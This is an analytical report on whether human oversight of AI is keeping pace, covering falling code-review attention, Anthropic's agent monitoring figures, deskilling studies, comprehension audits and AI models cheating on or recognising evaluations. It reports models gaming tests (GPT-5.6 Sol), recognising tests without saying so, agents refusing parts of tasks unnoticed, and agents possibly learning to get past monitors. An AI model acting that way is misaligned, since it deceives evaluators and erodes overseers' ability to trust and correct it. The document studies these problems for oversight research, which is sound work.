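| Merged changes | Reviewed by a person, early 2024 | Reviewed by a person, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
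|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI detected | 77% | 79% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| AI detected | none found | 71% | none found | 1.4 |
| Very high-volume accounts | 49% | 20% | 1.8 | 0.8 |

The comment rates cover only changes that a person reviewed. By June 2026, the rate was 46% of the baseline for changes with no detected AI and 36% for changes with detected AI.

The share of changes that people reviewed held up much better. Without the high-volume accounts, it was 77% in both early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. With them, it fell from 76% to 69%, mainly because their share of merged changes grew from 5% to 15%. Even a steady review rate leaves more code unreviewed when volume grows. The number of changes merged without human review rose from about 12,000 to 46,000 a quarter, although the number of active projects in the sample also more than doubled.

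Review for high-volume accounts fell sharply partly because new projects joined the sample. Among the 332 projects that were active in every quarter, people still reviewed 44% of these accounts' changes in June 2026, not far below the 49% in early 2024. New projects do less to explain the fall in comments. In the same 332 projects, the comment rate fell to 52% of its baseline for changes with no detected AI and to 36% of its baseline for changes with detected AI.

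### Whether reviewers did less work

Fewer comments per line need not mean fewer comments. If a contributor submits 2.83 times as much code and each line gets half as many comments, the total is

2.83 × 0.5 = 1.4,

an increase of about 40%. On this estimate, reviewers did more work than before while attention per line halved. That would be a rise in demand for oversight without a loss of capacity, like the office whose filings jumped from 80 to 300 a week while its staff could still check 100.

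The calculation is rough because the 2.83 is the median for 337 people and covers everything they submitted, while the comment rate pools thousands of authors and covers only code that people reviewed and merged. Even within one group, multiplying medians can give the wrong answer. Suppose three people's code grows by factors of 1, 3 and 10, and their comments per line change by factors of 1, 0.5 and 0.1. Multiplying the medians gives 1.5, but their total comments change by factors of 1, 1.5 and 1, so the median change is a factor of 1, or no change.

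The result also depends on the figures used. The last row of the table below multiplies each month's comment rate by the number of lines reviewed that month instead of using the medians, and it excludes the high-volume accounts.

| Calculation | Growth in code | Comments per line, relative to early 2024 | Growth in total comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| All regular contributors, with the rate halved | 2.83 | 0.50 | 1.42 |
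| Contributors with detected AI use, at the June 2026 rate | 3.02 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Contributors without it, at the June 2026 rate | 2.32 | 0.46 | 1.07 |
| Whole sample, second quarter of 2026 | 4.35 | 0.46 | 2.00 |

The number of comments in the whole sample doubled, from about 54,000 to 108,000. But the sample includes projects that were new or barely active in 2024, which brought reviewers with them. In the 332 projects active throughout, total comments rose by perhaps 30%, if code changes in those projects grew in size as much as they did elsewhere. Total comments did not fall in any of these estimates, so the open-source data give little support to the idea that reviewers' capacity has shrunk.

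The drop in comments per line probably exaggerates the loss of attention too. The average reviewed change grew from 366 lines to 626, and reviewers don't necessarily have more to say about a longer change. Comments per reviewed change fell by only about a fifth, from 1.45 to 1.14. The line counts also include automatically generated files, which nobody would normally read line by line.

The gap between the demand for oversight and actual oversight therefore depends on how much checking each new line needs. If AI-written code has as many errors per line as the code it replaced, nearly three times as much code needs nearly three times as much checking. The code needs less checking if much of it is routine tests that visibly fail when something is wrong.

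### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Unlike the open-source projects, this company had its own label for AI-written pull requests, and by the end of the study about 90% of pull requests carried it.

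The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Their changes also grew larger, so they weren't just splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Company-wide, pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them rose 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

He et al. found that the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Reviews with a written comment fell from 39% of pull requests to 21%, and approvals without a comment stayed at about half.

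For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. The number with a commented review rose from 39 to about 65, and the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. There were 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each wrote slightly more commented reviews on average. He and colleagues similarly find that the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while that reviewer's silent approvals roughly doubled.

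So the company's reviewers kept up their close reading and handled the extra demand mostly by approving changes without comment or leaving them for AI to review. This is the best evidence in the available data that demand for review can exceed people's capacity even when that capacity has not fallen.

Adopting AI apparently did no immediate harm. Developers were no more likely to revert changes after they adopted it, and the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly across the company. In the two weeks after an AI-written change merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than to open a new feature. The share of pull requests that eventually merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues consider essentially flat.

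Less human review therefore does not necessarily lead to more defects, at least not quickly. Some of the lost review may have been a formality, because reviewers already approved half of all pull requests without comment before the change. The AI reviewers may also have caught defects that people no longer looked for.

But the quality measures used to judge review depend, like review itself, on people noticing faults. If people read less code, they may also find fewer faults to revert afterwards. He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests as a whole (1.8-fold), but it is unclear whether these fixes repaired old faults or new AI-written ones. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they do not rule out gradual problems, such as code becoming harder to maintain.

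The result is less reassuring for AI safety than for ordinary software. When a customer-support product breaks, customers complain and someone reverts the change. A subtle mistake in a safety test might do nothing except make a dangerous model look safe, so nobody would have a reason to revert it.

### Whether AI caused the drop in attention

AI-written changes get less attention than other changes in some comparisons and more in others. In the open-source AI projects, people reviewed a smaller share of changes with detected AI use than of other changes, typically by about eight percentage points. But this gap disappears when projects are weighted by their number of regular contributors instead of their number of pull requests, so a few very busy projects may account for it.

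*On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, finds that most AI-assisted pull requests closed without an explicit review. Contributors who did not own the code they were changing got their AI-assisted work approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than even core members did. This is worrying because the people who know the code least presumably need the most checking.

By contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents it studied received more comments on average than those from people, although those from all five merged faster. Comment counts can mislead if they include automated reviewers, which wrote about half of all comments at the company He and colleagues studied. When they counted only human comments, and compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, AI-written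 changes still got about 9% more comments than other changes. AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to merge after their first human review.

Reviewers gave less attention to changes of all kinds, both at the company and in the open-source projects, and these comparisons suggest that they do not neglect AI-written code in particular. This would be expected if AI adds pull requests to a shared queue, since a reviewer with twice as many has less time for each one, whoever wrote it. Comparing AI-written and human-written changes within the same project can't detect this effect, because both get less attention.

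We would also expect a general decline if AI were not the cause. The comment rate for open-source changes without detected AI had already fallen to 72% of its baseline by October 2025, when Bodkin and colleagues found AI in only about 3% of pull requests. AI tools that leave no trace might explain part of that early fall, but so could larger changes, newer projects with looser habits, or automated reviewers that handle the small points people used to raise.

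The amount of code submitted is a little more informative. Contributors with detected AI use submitted about three times as much code as in early 2024, while those without it submitted 2.3 times as much. If the second group used no AI, most of the growth would have happened without AI. But that group probably had some undetected use, in which case the comparison understates AI's effect.

The company's data provide stronger evidence that AI increased the amount of code to review, because its developers adopted the tools at different times and He and colleagues could compare each person's output before and after. Output was flat before adoption and rose afterward. They estimate that, at the level of use in April 2026, AI led a developer to produce about 1.5 times as many pull requests. Two stricter methods gave smaller estimates, one of them too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

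They could not do the same for review, since all the company's developers share one pool of reviewers. Management also made choices that adopting AI did not require. It set a target that rewarded merging code, and late in the study it began letting AI approve some changes automatically. It could have hired more reviewers or kept a target for human review alongside the one for output.

A better test would compare projects with each other. If AI is responsible, comments per change should have fallen most in projects where the volume of AI-written code grew fastest relative to the number of reviewers. This should hold even for changes that people wrote themselves. The GitHub records are public, so researchers could run this test now.

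### What automated review can replace

Anthropic now has Claude check every proposed change to its code for bugs and security flaws before merging it. In *When AI builds itself*, the company estimates that these checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot website.

These bugs had got past the company's engineers and any other checks it had at the time, so catching a third of them would have made its website more reliable. The result is good evidence for using an AI reviewer alongside human reviewers.

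The estimate is much weaker evidence about replacing human reviewers with AI, because it covers only bugs that reached users, not those that people caught in review. Suppose programmers write 100 bugs and human reviewers catch 80. An AI reviewer that catches a third of the other 20 leaves about 13. If the company then stops human review, the number of bugs that reach users depends on how many of the original 80 the AI reviewer would have caught.

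| Reviewers | Bugs caught | Bugs missed |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 80 | 20 |
| People and AI | 87 | 13 |
| AI only, if it catches 95% of the bugs people catch | 83 | 17 |
| AI only, if it catches 60% of the bugs people catch | 55 | 45 |

Anthropic's estimate is compatible with every row of this table. A company could find out which of the last two rows is closer to the truth by running the AI reviewer on old pull requests where people found bugs, using the code from before the fixes. It would also need to count false alarms, since a tool that flags every change would catch every bug.

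Companies that have already cut back on human review also need a fair sample. They could pick a few hundred low-risk changes at random, have people read half of them closely before they merge, and compare the defects found in each half over the next year. Without random selection, people will tend to review the difficult changes, which could make it look as if review causes defects.

Claude wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, and the company warns that human review will become the bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude produces it. A company in a hurry can remove that bottleneck by reviewing less of the code. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying he barely looks at raw code any more. This is one person's account of his own habits, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes the share of its merged code that a person has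 read.

### Approving what agents do

Agents also run commands, delete files and start experiments, and a harmful action may cause damage before anyone reads a pull request. As a safeguard, Claude Code originally asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), users approve 93% of these requests, and over time many stop paying close attention to what they approve.

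Most of the requests may be harmless, so the 93% approval rate does not prove that users are inattentive. A company could measure inattention better by inserting a few fake requests that users should refuse and counting how often they approve them. But Anthropic was worried enough to build an alternative in which AI classifiers approve or block actions.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development* reports on an Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving every step in advance to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong, which may well be better oversight than clicking through prompts.

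Agents are harder to monitor when they work longer without stopping. Anthropic found that in the longest Claude Code sessions, the time the agent worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months.

### Anthropic's monitoring figures

AI agents inside Anthropic take too many actions for people to approve each one. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. Reviewing each decision for ten seconds would take more than 17,000 full-time staff.

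So other software does nearly all of the checking. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that a monitor screens every action before an agent carries it out, and that it blocked about one decision in 47,000. That comes to about 21,000 blocked decisions in the month, or nearly 700 a day. A second system reads transcripts of the agents' work afterwards. According to Business Today, it flagged one or two transcripts per thousand for further review, and about 50 high-priority cases a week went to human reviewers.

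The share of transcripts that people see this way depends on the total number of transcripts. A billion decisions a month is about 226 million a week, and dividing that by the average number of decisions per transcript gives an estimate of the weekly total. The table assumes that the second system covers the same agents and flags 1.5 transcripts per thousand.

| Decisions per transcript (assumed) | Transcripts a week | Flagged a week | Share of flagged transcripts that reach people | Share of all transcripts that reach people |
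|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75 million | 113,000 | 1 in 2,300 | 1 in 1.5 million |
| 100 | 2.3 million | 3,400 | 1 in 68 | 1 in 45,000 |
| 1,000 | 226,000 | 340 | 1 in 7 | 1 in 4,500 |

If the system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, as in the first row, people see one in 2,000 flagged transcripts. Agents that work for hours probably make far more than three decisions per transcript, which would mean people see a larger share. But under any of these assumptions, people see fewer than one transcript in 4,000 through this process. Staff also see agents' work during their normal work, so people read more than this in total.

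A tiny share of human review is not alarming in itself. Airport security staff search few bags by hand because a scanner has already checked them all, and this works if the scanner is good. Here, it depends on how many serious problems the monitors miss, which can't be determined from the published rates. If the system finds fifty cases a week, it could be catching nearly all of 55 serious problems or only 1% of 5,000.

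The number of cases may also depend more on how many the reviewers can handle than on how the agents behave. If Anthropic chose its threshold so that a small team could keep up, about 50 cases would reach people each week whether the agents were behaving well or badly. Similarly, if the monitor blocked one decision in 100,000 next year, agents might have become safer or better at getting past the monitor.

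A count of blocked actions would miss some failures. When agents refused to do parts of a task and nobody noticed for three days, the damage came from work left undone. A monitor that looks for harmful actions has nothing to block in such a case.

Random samples are poor at finding rare problems that monitors miss, just as they are with those that AI graders miss. If people read 3,000 unflagged transcripts and found nothing serious, 2.3 million transcripts a week could still plausibly contain as many as 2,300 undetected problems. Planting known violations, as METR did when it tested the monitoring in March 2026, is a more practical way to measure how often the monitors catch rare behaviour, provided the planted cases resemble what a misbehaving agent would do.

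The August figures have no earlier baseline, so they cannot show whether human oversight of agents is shrinking. Anthropic has said it will publish such measurements regularly. Adding the number of transcripts and the hours people spend reading them would be especially useful, because together they would show whether only 50 cases a week need human attention or whether reviewers don't have time for more.

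## Whether people lose the skill to check AI work

Counts of reviews and comments show how much checking people do, but not how good they are at it. The most direct measure of their skill is how well they judge work without help from AI.

People worried that automation erodes this ability long before today's AI. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". As *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises it, the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose their skills and their awareness of what is going on, so they are least prepared when it matters most. Automation removes the practice operators need to supervise it, and they usually have to take over in unusual situations, which are the hardest to handle.

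For people to lose the skill to check AI work, they must practise it less and get worse as a result. There is some evidence that they practise less. In a survey reported in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), programmers said that when they work with AI they review fewer pull requests, step through code with a debugger less, and more often lose track of what their code is supposed to do. But they reported practically no change in finding and fixing bugs, and a survey cannot show whether they have become worse at it.

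Some experiments test whether people who rely on AI acquire a skill, and others test whether experienced people lose a skill they already had.

### Skills that people never acquire

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to learn Trio, a package of ready-made code that none of them had used. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write complete, correct solutions. Participants had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks, then took a quiz, without AI, on debugging, reading code and the ideas behind Trio.

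The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (p = 0.010). Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, although 4.15 out of 27 is 15%. Cohen's d, the difference between the groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores, was 0.74. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person who learned without AI would outscore a random person who learned with it about 70% of the time. With 26 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for d runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.3, so the true effect could be small or very large.

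The AI group was not significantly faster on average, though all of its members finished the second task and four people in the other group did not. The largest gap in quiz scores was on debugging questions, probably because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. The comparison by question type was exploratory, but it is worrying for oversight because debugging is the part of the quiz closest to checking AI-written code.

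How people used the assistant seemed to matter. The four who delegated everything to it scored 39% on average, while the seven who asked it only conceptual questions scored 65% and took about two and a half minutes longer. These groups are very small, and participants chose their own approach, so those who asked conceptual questions may already have been better learners.

Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had at least seven years of coding experience. The AI group scored lower at every level of experience, so the result is not limited to beginners.

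The study measured failure to learn a skill rather than loss of one, since none of the participants knew the Trio library beforehand. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, and the AI group might have caught up after a few weeks of using the library at work.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people understand code they have just accepted, which is closer to oversight. Fifty-four computer science students built a small web game, some with an agent that edited their code directly and the others with a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The students then answered questions about their own code from memory.

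Agent users wrote more accurate programs but understood them much less (d above 0.8). The other group had some AI help too, so the gap may understate the difference between using an agent and using no AI.

In both groups, students who scored higher on a background quiz understood their code better. But among agent users, stronger and weaker programmers submitted equally accurate code, so a manager who saw only the finished programs could not have told which students understood their code.

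In a final task, everyone extended their game without the agent. Agent users did slightly better because they started with better code. Balepur and colleagues report that agent users did worse than other students whose first versions were equally good. That comparison is less convincing than the comprehension result, because someone who wrote a good first version with little help is probably a stronger programmer than someone whose agent wrote it. Adjusting for background quiz scores accounts for some of that difference, but perhaps not all.

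### Skills that experienced people lose

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, and AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues covered four Polish centres that introduced an AI colonoscopy tool in late 2021 and then used it for some examinations but not others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with those done without it in the three months after (Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). The 19 doctors were highly experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

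The doctors' unaided adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, with a 95% confidence interval for the fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. In the 648 examinations after the AI tool arrived, they found adenomas in about 39 fewer patients than they would have at the earlier rate. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change, but these were so rare that a fall of almost half is also consistent with the data.

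Zhou mainly objects that the before-and-after design cannot separate the effect of AI from other changes. The patients differed between the two periods, and it is unclear how the study selected them. The study gives no figures for how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. It also had no comparison group of doctors who never got the tool.

However, one difference between the patients strengthens the result. The share of men rose from 38% to 45%, and men are more likely to have adenomas, so that change alone should have raised the detection rate.

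In an interview with The Hospitalist, the researchers said that the rate fell for most of the doctors, and fell more in centres that had started with higher rates. The larger fall in those centres is weak evidence that AI harms the best doctors most, because centres with unusually high rates in one period tend to have lower ones in the next by chance. That tendency cannot explain why the overall rate fell.

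In a Norwegian trial, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues found no loss of skill (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth of any kind) of at least 5 millimetres.

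| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more with AI, and neither group was significantly worse after losing it than before getting it. Mori also co-wrote the Polish study, so the disagreement is not between rival research teams.

Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the study measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once people go back to working alone. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more with AI than without it, which suggests that they never came to rely on it. A count that leaves out small polyps would also not show a decline in finding them.

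The Norwegian trial also does not rule out a real loss among experienced doctors. Its confidence interval for them includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

Other studies have mixed results or are too small to be conclusive. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced, although doctors may have been improving with experience anyway. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that trainees who learned with AI later performed better, but they studied only six doctors. Their finding about learning is the opposite of Shen and Tamkin's, perhaps because a tool that points out growths can teach trainees what to look for, whereas an assistant that writes the code leaves learners with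 less practice.

Budzyń and colleagues say their study suggests hypotheses rather than firm conclusions. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, also treats it as an early signal that does not establish how large or lasting the loss is. Their caution seems right. The evidence that people learn less when AI does the work comes from randomized experiments, so it is considerably better than the evidence that experts forget what they know.

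### How far this carries to regulators and safety researchers

None of these studies tested regulatory staff or AI safety researchers, and there may be no comparable data on either group. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) gives a general reason for such gaps. Experiments can measure what people learn, but only in small groups. Usage records cover huge numbers of people but do not show what they learned. The paper does not claim that AI is eroding learning at scale.

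The programming experiments apply best to safety researchers, who also have to read unfamiliar code and find out why it fails. But much of their work is deciding whether an experiment supports its conclusion, and neither programming experiment tested that skill.

The colonoscopy results are weak evidence about whether regulators will lose their skills. A doctor does the same visual search hundreds of times, and a laboratory soon confirms what the growths were. An official may read only a handful of safety reports a year and never find out which judgements were wrong. The official therefore has less routine practice to lose, but would also be slower to notice a decline in skill.

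In a young field that hires quickly, newcomers who never learn to check work without AI may matter more than experienced people who lose the skill. Suppose each member of a safety team can find 80 of 100 planted errors without AI, and a random fifth of the team leaves every year. Their replacements learned the job with AI and can find only 60 without it. After three years, about half of the original members remain and the team's average has fallen from 80 to 70, although nobody has lost any skill. A study that tested the same people before and after, as the Norwegian trial did, would show no decline.

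Indirect signs of skill loss cannot replace a test of the skill itself. Some researchers at AI developers say they barely read code any more, and reviewers in open-source AI projects write fewer comments per line of code, but either group might still check code well if they had to work without AI.

People who score well without AI may still miss an AI system's mistakes, because they may defer to answers that sound confident. In studies that Sánchez reviews, the accuracy of people reading medical images fell sharply when the AI's suggestions were wrong, and wrong advice misled even doctors who had been trained in how AI works. A complete test would therefore measure people alone and then with an AI assistant whose answers contain planted errors.

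Keeping participants from using AI is hard. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% and then 25% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. For the main study, Shen and Tamkin moved to a platform where they could check screen recordings.

### Comprehension audits

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, by Bodkin and colleagues, proposes a check for AI developers. In a comprehension audit, independent experts choose a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and ask the people responsible to explain it. The meeting resembles a doctoral oral exam and might last 90 minutes.

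Staff can use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or answer the auditors' questions. They get little notice, so they can't cram, and auditors judge what staff understood when they accepted the work. For every important part of the work, at least one person has to be able to explain the design, what the code does and why the team made its choices. Nobody has to explain why a model behaves as it does if the field doesn't know.

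If a team fails, the company has to pause the release of anything that depends on the work until the team understands it. A unit that fails repeatedly could lose its authority to release systems. The proposal also bars companies from punishing individuals, partly because people who fear for their jobs have more reason to cheat.

Auditors can examine only a sample. If a share f of all pieces of work would fail, the chance that a randomly chosen piece passes is 1 − f, and the chance that n of them all pass is (1 − f)^n. So

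chance of at least one detection = 1 − (1 − f)^n.

At a 25% failure rate, the chance of seeing at least one failure in 17 audits is 1 − 0.75^17, or about 99%. At a 5% failure rate, it takes 90 audits to reach 99%.

| Failure rate | Chance that 17 audits find a failure | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 58% | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 83% | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 99% | 9 | 17 |

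Bodkin and colleagues consider 17 audits a quarter a modest budget. That is enough to detect a widespread problem at a company, but if all 17 teams pass, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 16%.

Finding at least one failure isn't very informative either. In 17 audits, the chance of that is 83% if a tenth of the work is beyond a company's staff and 99% if a quarter is, so it barely helps to distinguish the two cases. The number of failures is more useful, since the audits would find about two on average in the first case and four in the second.

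The formula also assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they miss half, a 25% failure rate looks like 12.5%, and they need 35 audits instead of 17 for a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. Auditors may use AI to prepare, so they could be losing the same skills as the people they question, although the proposal requires them to rely on their own understanding in the meeting.

Nobody has yet tried these audits at an AI developer. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the grading rules are immature and that few outside organisations have the expertise to do the audits. They add that most of those organisations depend on developers' voluntary cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, but neither promise includes testing what staff understand.

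Another weakness of the audits as an indicator of lost capacity is that they would have no baseline from before AI agents, so a 25% failure rate, for example, might have been normal in 2019. Auditors could partly get around this by comparing mostly AI-written work with mostly human-written work of similar difficulty in the same company. The audits might also change what they measure, because people check more carefully when they expect to answer for their decisions. That would be good for safety but would make the results a poor guide to companies without audits.

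### Whether higher-level tools make up for lost skill

The main counterargument is that people have always given up lower-level skills as their tools improved, without losing control of the result, as programmers did when they moved on from assembly code. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) make this case in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study. They call the change "skill reallocation" and compare it with calculators and autopilot. A doctor who no longer has to scan every frame for growths could focus more on exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about any growths.

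Medicine provides good evidence that this can work. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in which screening with AI support found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and cut the work of reading scans by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI support. Even if the radiologists had become somewhat worse at reading scans without AI, their patients would still have been better off.

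The reply is strongest for skills that checking AI work doesn't require. Shen and Tamkin left questions about writing code out of their quiz partly because they expect remembering exact syntax to matter less in future. The reply is weaker for debugging, where they found the largest gap, because people use debugging to find the tool's mistakes. AI agents are less reliable than compilers or calculators, and a person who can't find an agent's mistakes has lost some control over it, even if more work gets done.

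Budzyń and colleagues, replying to van de Sande and colleagues in the same issue of the journal, cite research in which heavy automation weakened pilots' manual flying. This makes autopilot a less reassuring example than van de Sande and colleagues intend.

But van de Sande and colleagues think reallocation becomes unsafe if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when AI is absent or misleading. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and separate records of performance with and without it.

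## AI models that cheat on tests or recognise them

To oversee AI, people need to check finished work, but also to know what a model might do before they release it or give it more freedom. Nobody can reliably predict this by inspecting the numbers inside the model, so developers and outside evaluators give it tasks and observe what it does. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes such tests as the main evidence behind the industry's arguments that its systems are safe.

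A model that cheats on a test or recognises it can reduce evaluators' capacity, even if the evaluators keep their skills and budgets. Cheating means getting a better score by exploiting a flaw in the test or breaking its rules instead of solving the task. This mainly spoils measurements of what a model can do. A model that recognises a test may act differently than it would with real users, which mainly spoils measurements of how it tends to behave.

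A high rate of cheating on tests does not imply a high rate of recognising them, or the reverse. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), models exploited flaws in their tasks but hardly ever mentioned a test in their written reasoning. They may sometimes have recognised one without mentioning it.

### One model, three scores

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in June but could not settle on a score for its 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by the time a person would need, that the model completes half the time. It is not how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out.

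To find the horizon, METR gives a model software tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to the results. A simple curve of this kind is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%.

Suppose b is 1 and a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 20 hours. It solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. If p is its success rate, the formula gives a horizon of 20 × p / (1 − p) hours, so the horizon depends on how the four cheating attempts are counted. The table shows this invented example alongside METR's real estimates.

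| Cheating attempts count as | Success rate (example) | Horizon (example) | Horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 4 of 10 | 13 hours | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (discarded) | 4 of 6 | 40 hours | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | 8 of 10 | 80 hours | Over 270 hours | None published |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives too low a time horizon if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do, and the resulting time horizon was far beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks.

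Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated would bias the result upwards if the model cheats mostly on tasks it finds hard, because the remaining attempts would be on easier tasks. It also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The resulting interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years.

METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. All three also depend on detecting cheating, because an undetected cheat counts as a success under any scoring rule.

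The estimate depends heavily on the choice of rule. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. METR, an outside evaluator, concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models and could not fully automate AI research. Because its own test had failed, it had to base this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores supplied by OpenAI, the company it was evaluating.

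METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same standard software. The result depends on more than the model, because METR believes the wording of prompts and instructions also affects how often models cheat.

METR also found it somewhat reassuring that the models misbehaved so openly. It reasoned that if OpenAI and METR could catch this much cheating, they would probably also have caught something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. METR would worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A fall in the rate could therefore be a good or bad sign, as with Anthropic's count of blocked actions.

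### How researchers measure recognition

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites an early example of evaluation awareness, in which Claude 3 Opus spontaneously reasoned about whether a retrieval task was a test. Researchers now measure evaluation awareness by reading what models say, asking them whether they are being tested, or examining their internals.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a second AI model can search this text for any mention of a test. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), this is the usual method in system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. It gives only a lower bound on how often models recognise tests, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

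Researchers can also show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test or from real use. Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound on how well the model recognises tests unprompted, since a model that can't tell when asked is unlikely to notice on its own. But this assumes that the model answers honestly, which they did not check.

Researchers with access to a model's internals can also search its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) for a pattern that differs between tests and real conversations. A probe is a simple formula that turns these numbers into a score.

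These methods can give conflicting results for the same model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried two of them on Claude Opus 4.6 and its predecessors, and Anthropic published the results in the model's system card.

| Model | Mentions a test | Picks the test out of two conversations | Recognises a single test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.4% | 62% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.0% | 72% | 12.5% |
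| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.3% | 80% | 45.5% |

Opus 4.6 mentioned tests far less often than the older models but was better at recognising them. Anyone who tracked only its written reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking.

Models' internal signals of test awareness correspond only weakly to the awareness they state. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built probes for six openly available models. All six probes could distinguish tests from real conversations to some extent, but a judge model found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's outputs. Across individual prompts, the correlation between the probe's score and the judge's never exceeded 0.19. For four of the six models, a probe pointing in a random direction did at least as well.

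### What AUROC means

Most studies that ask models directly, or use probes, report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real conversation, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

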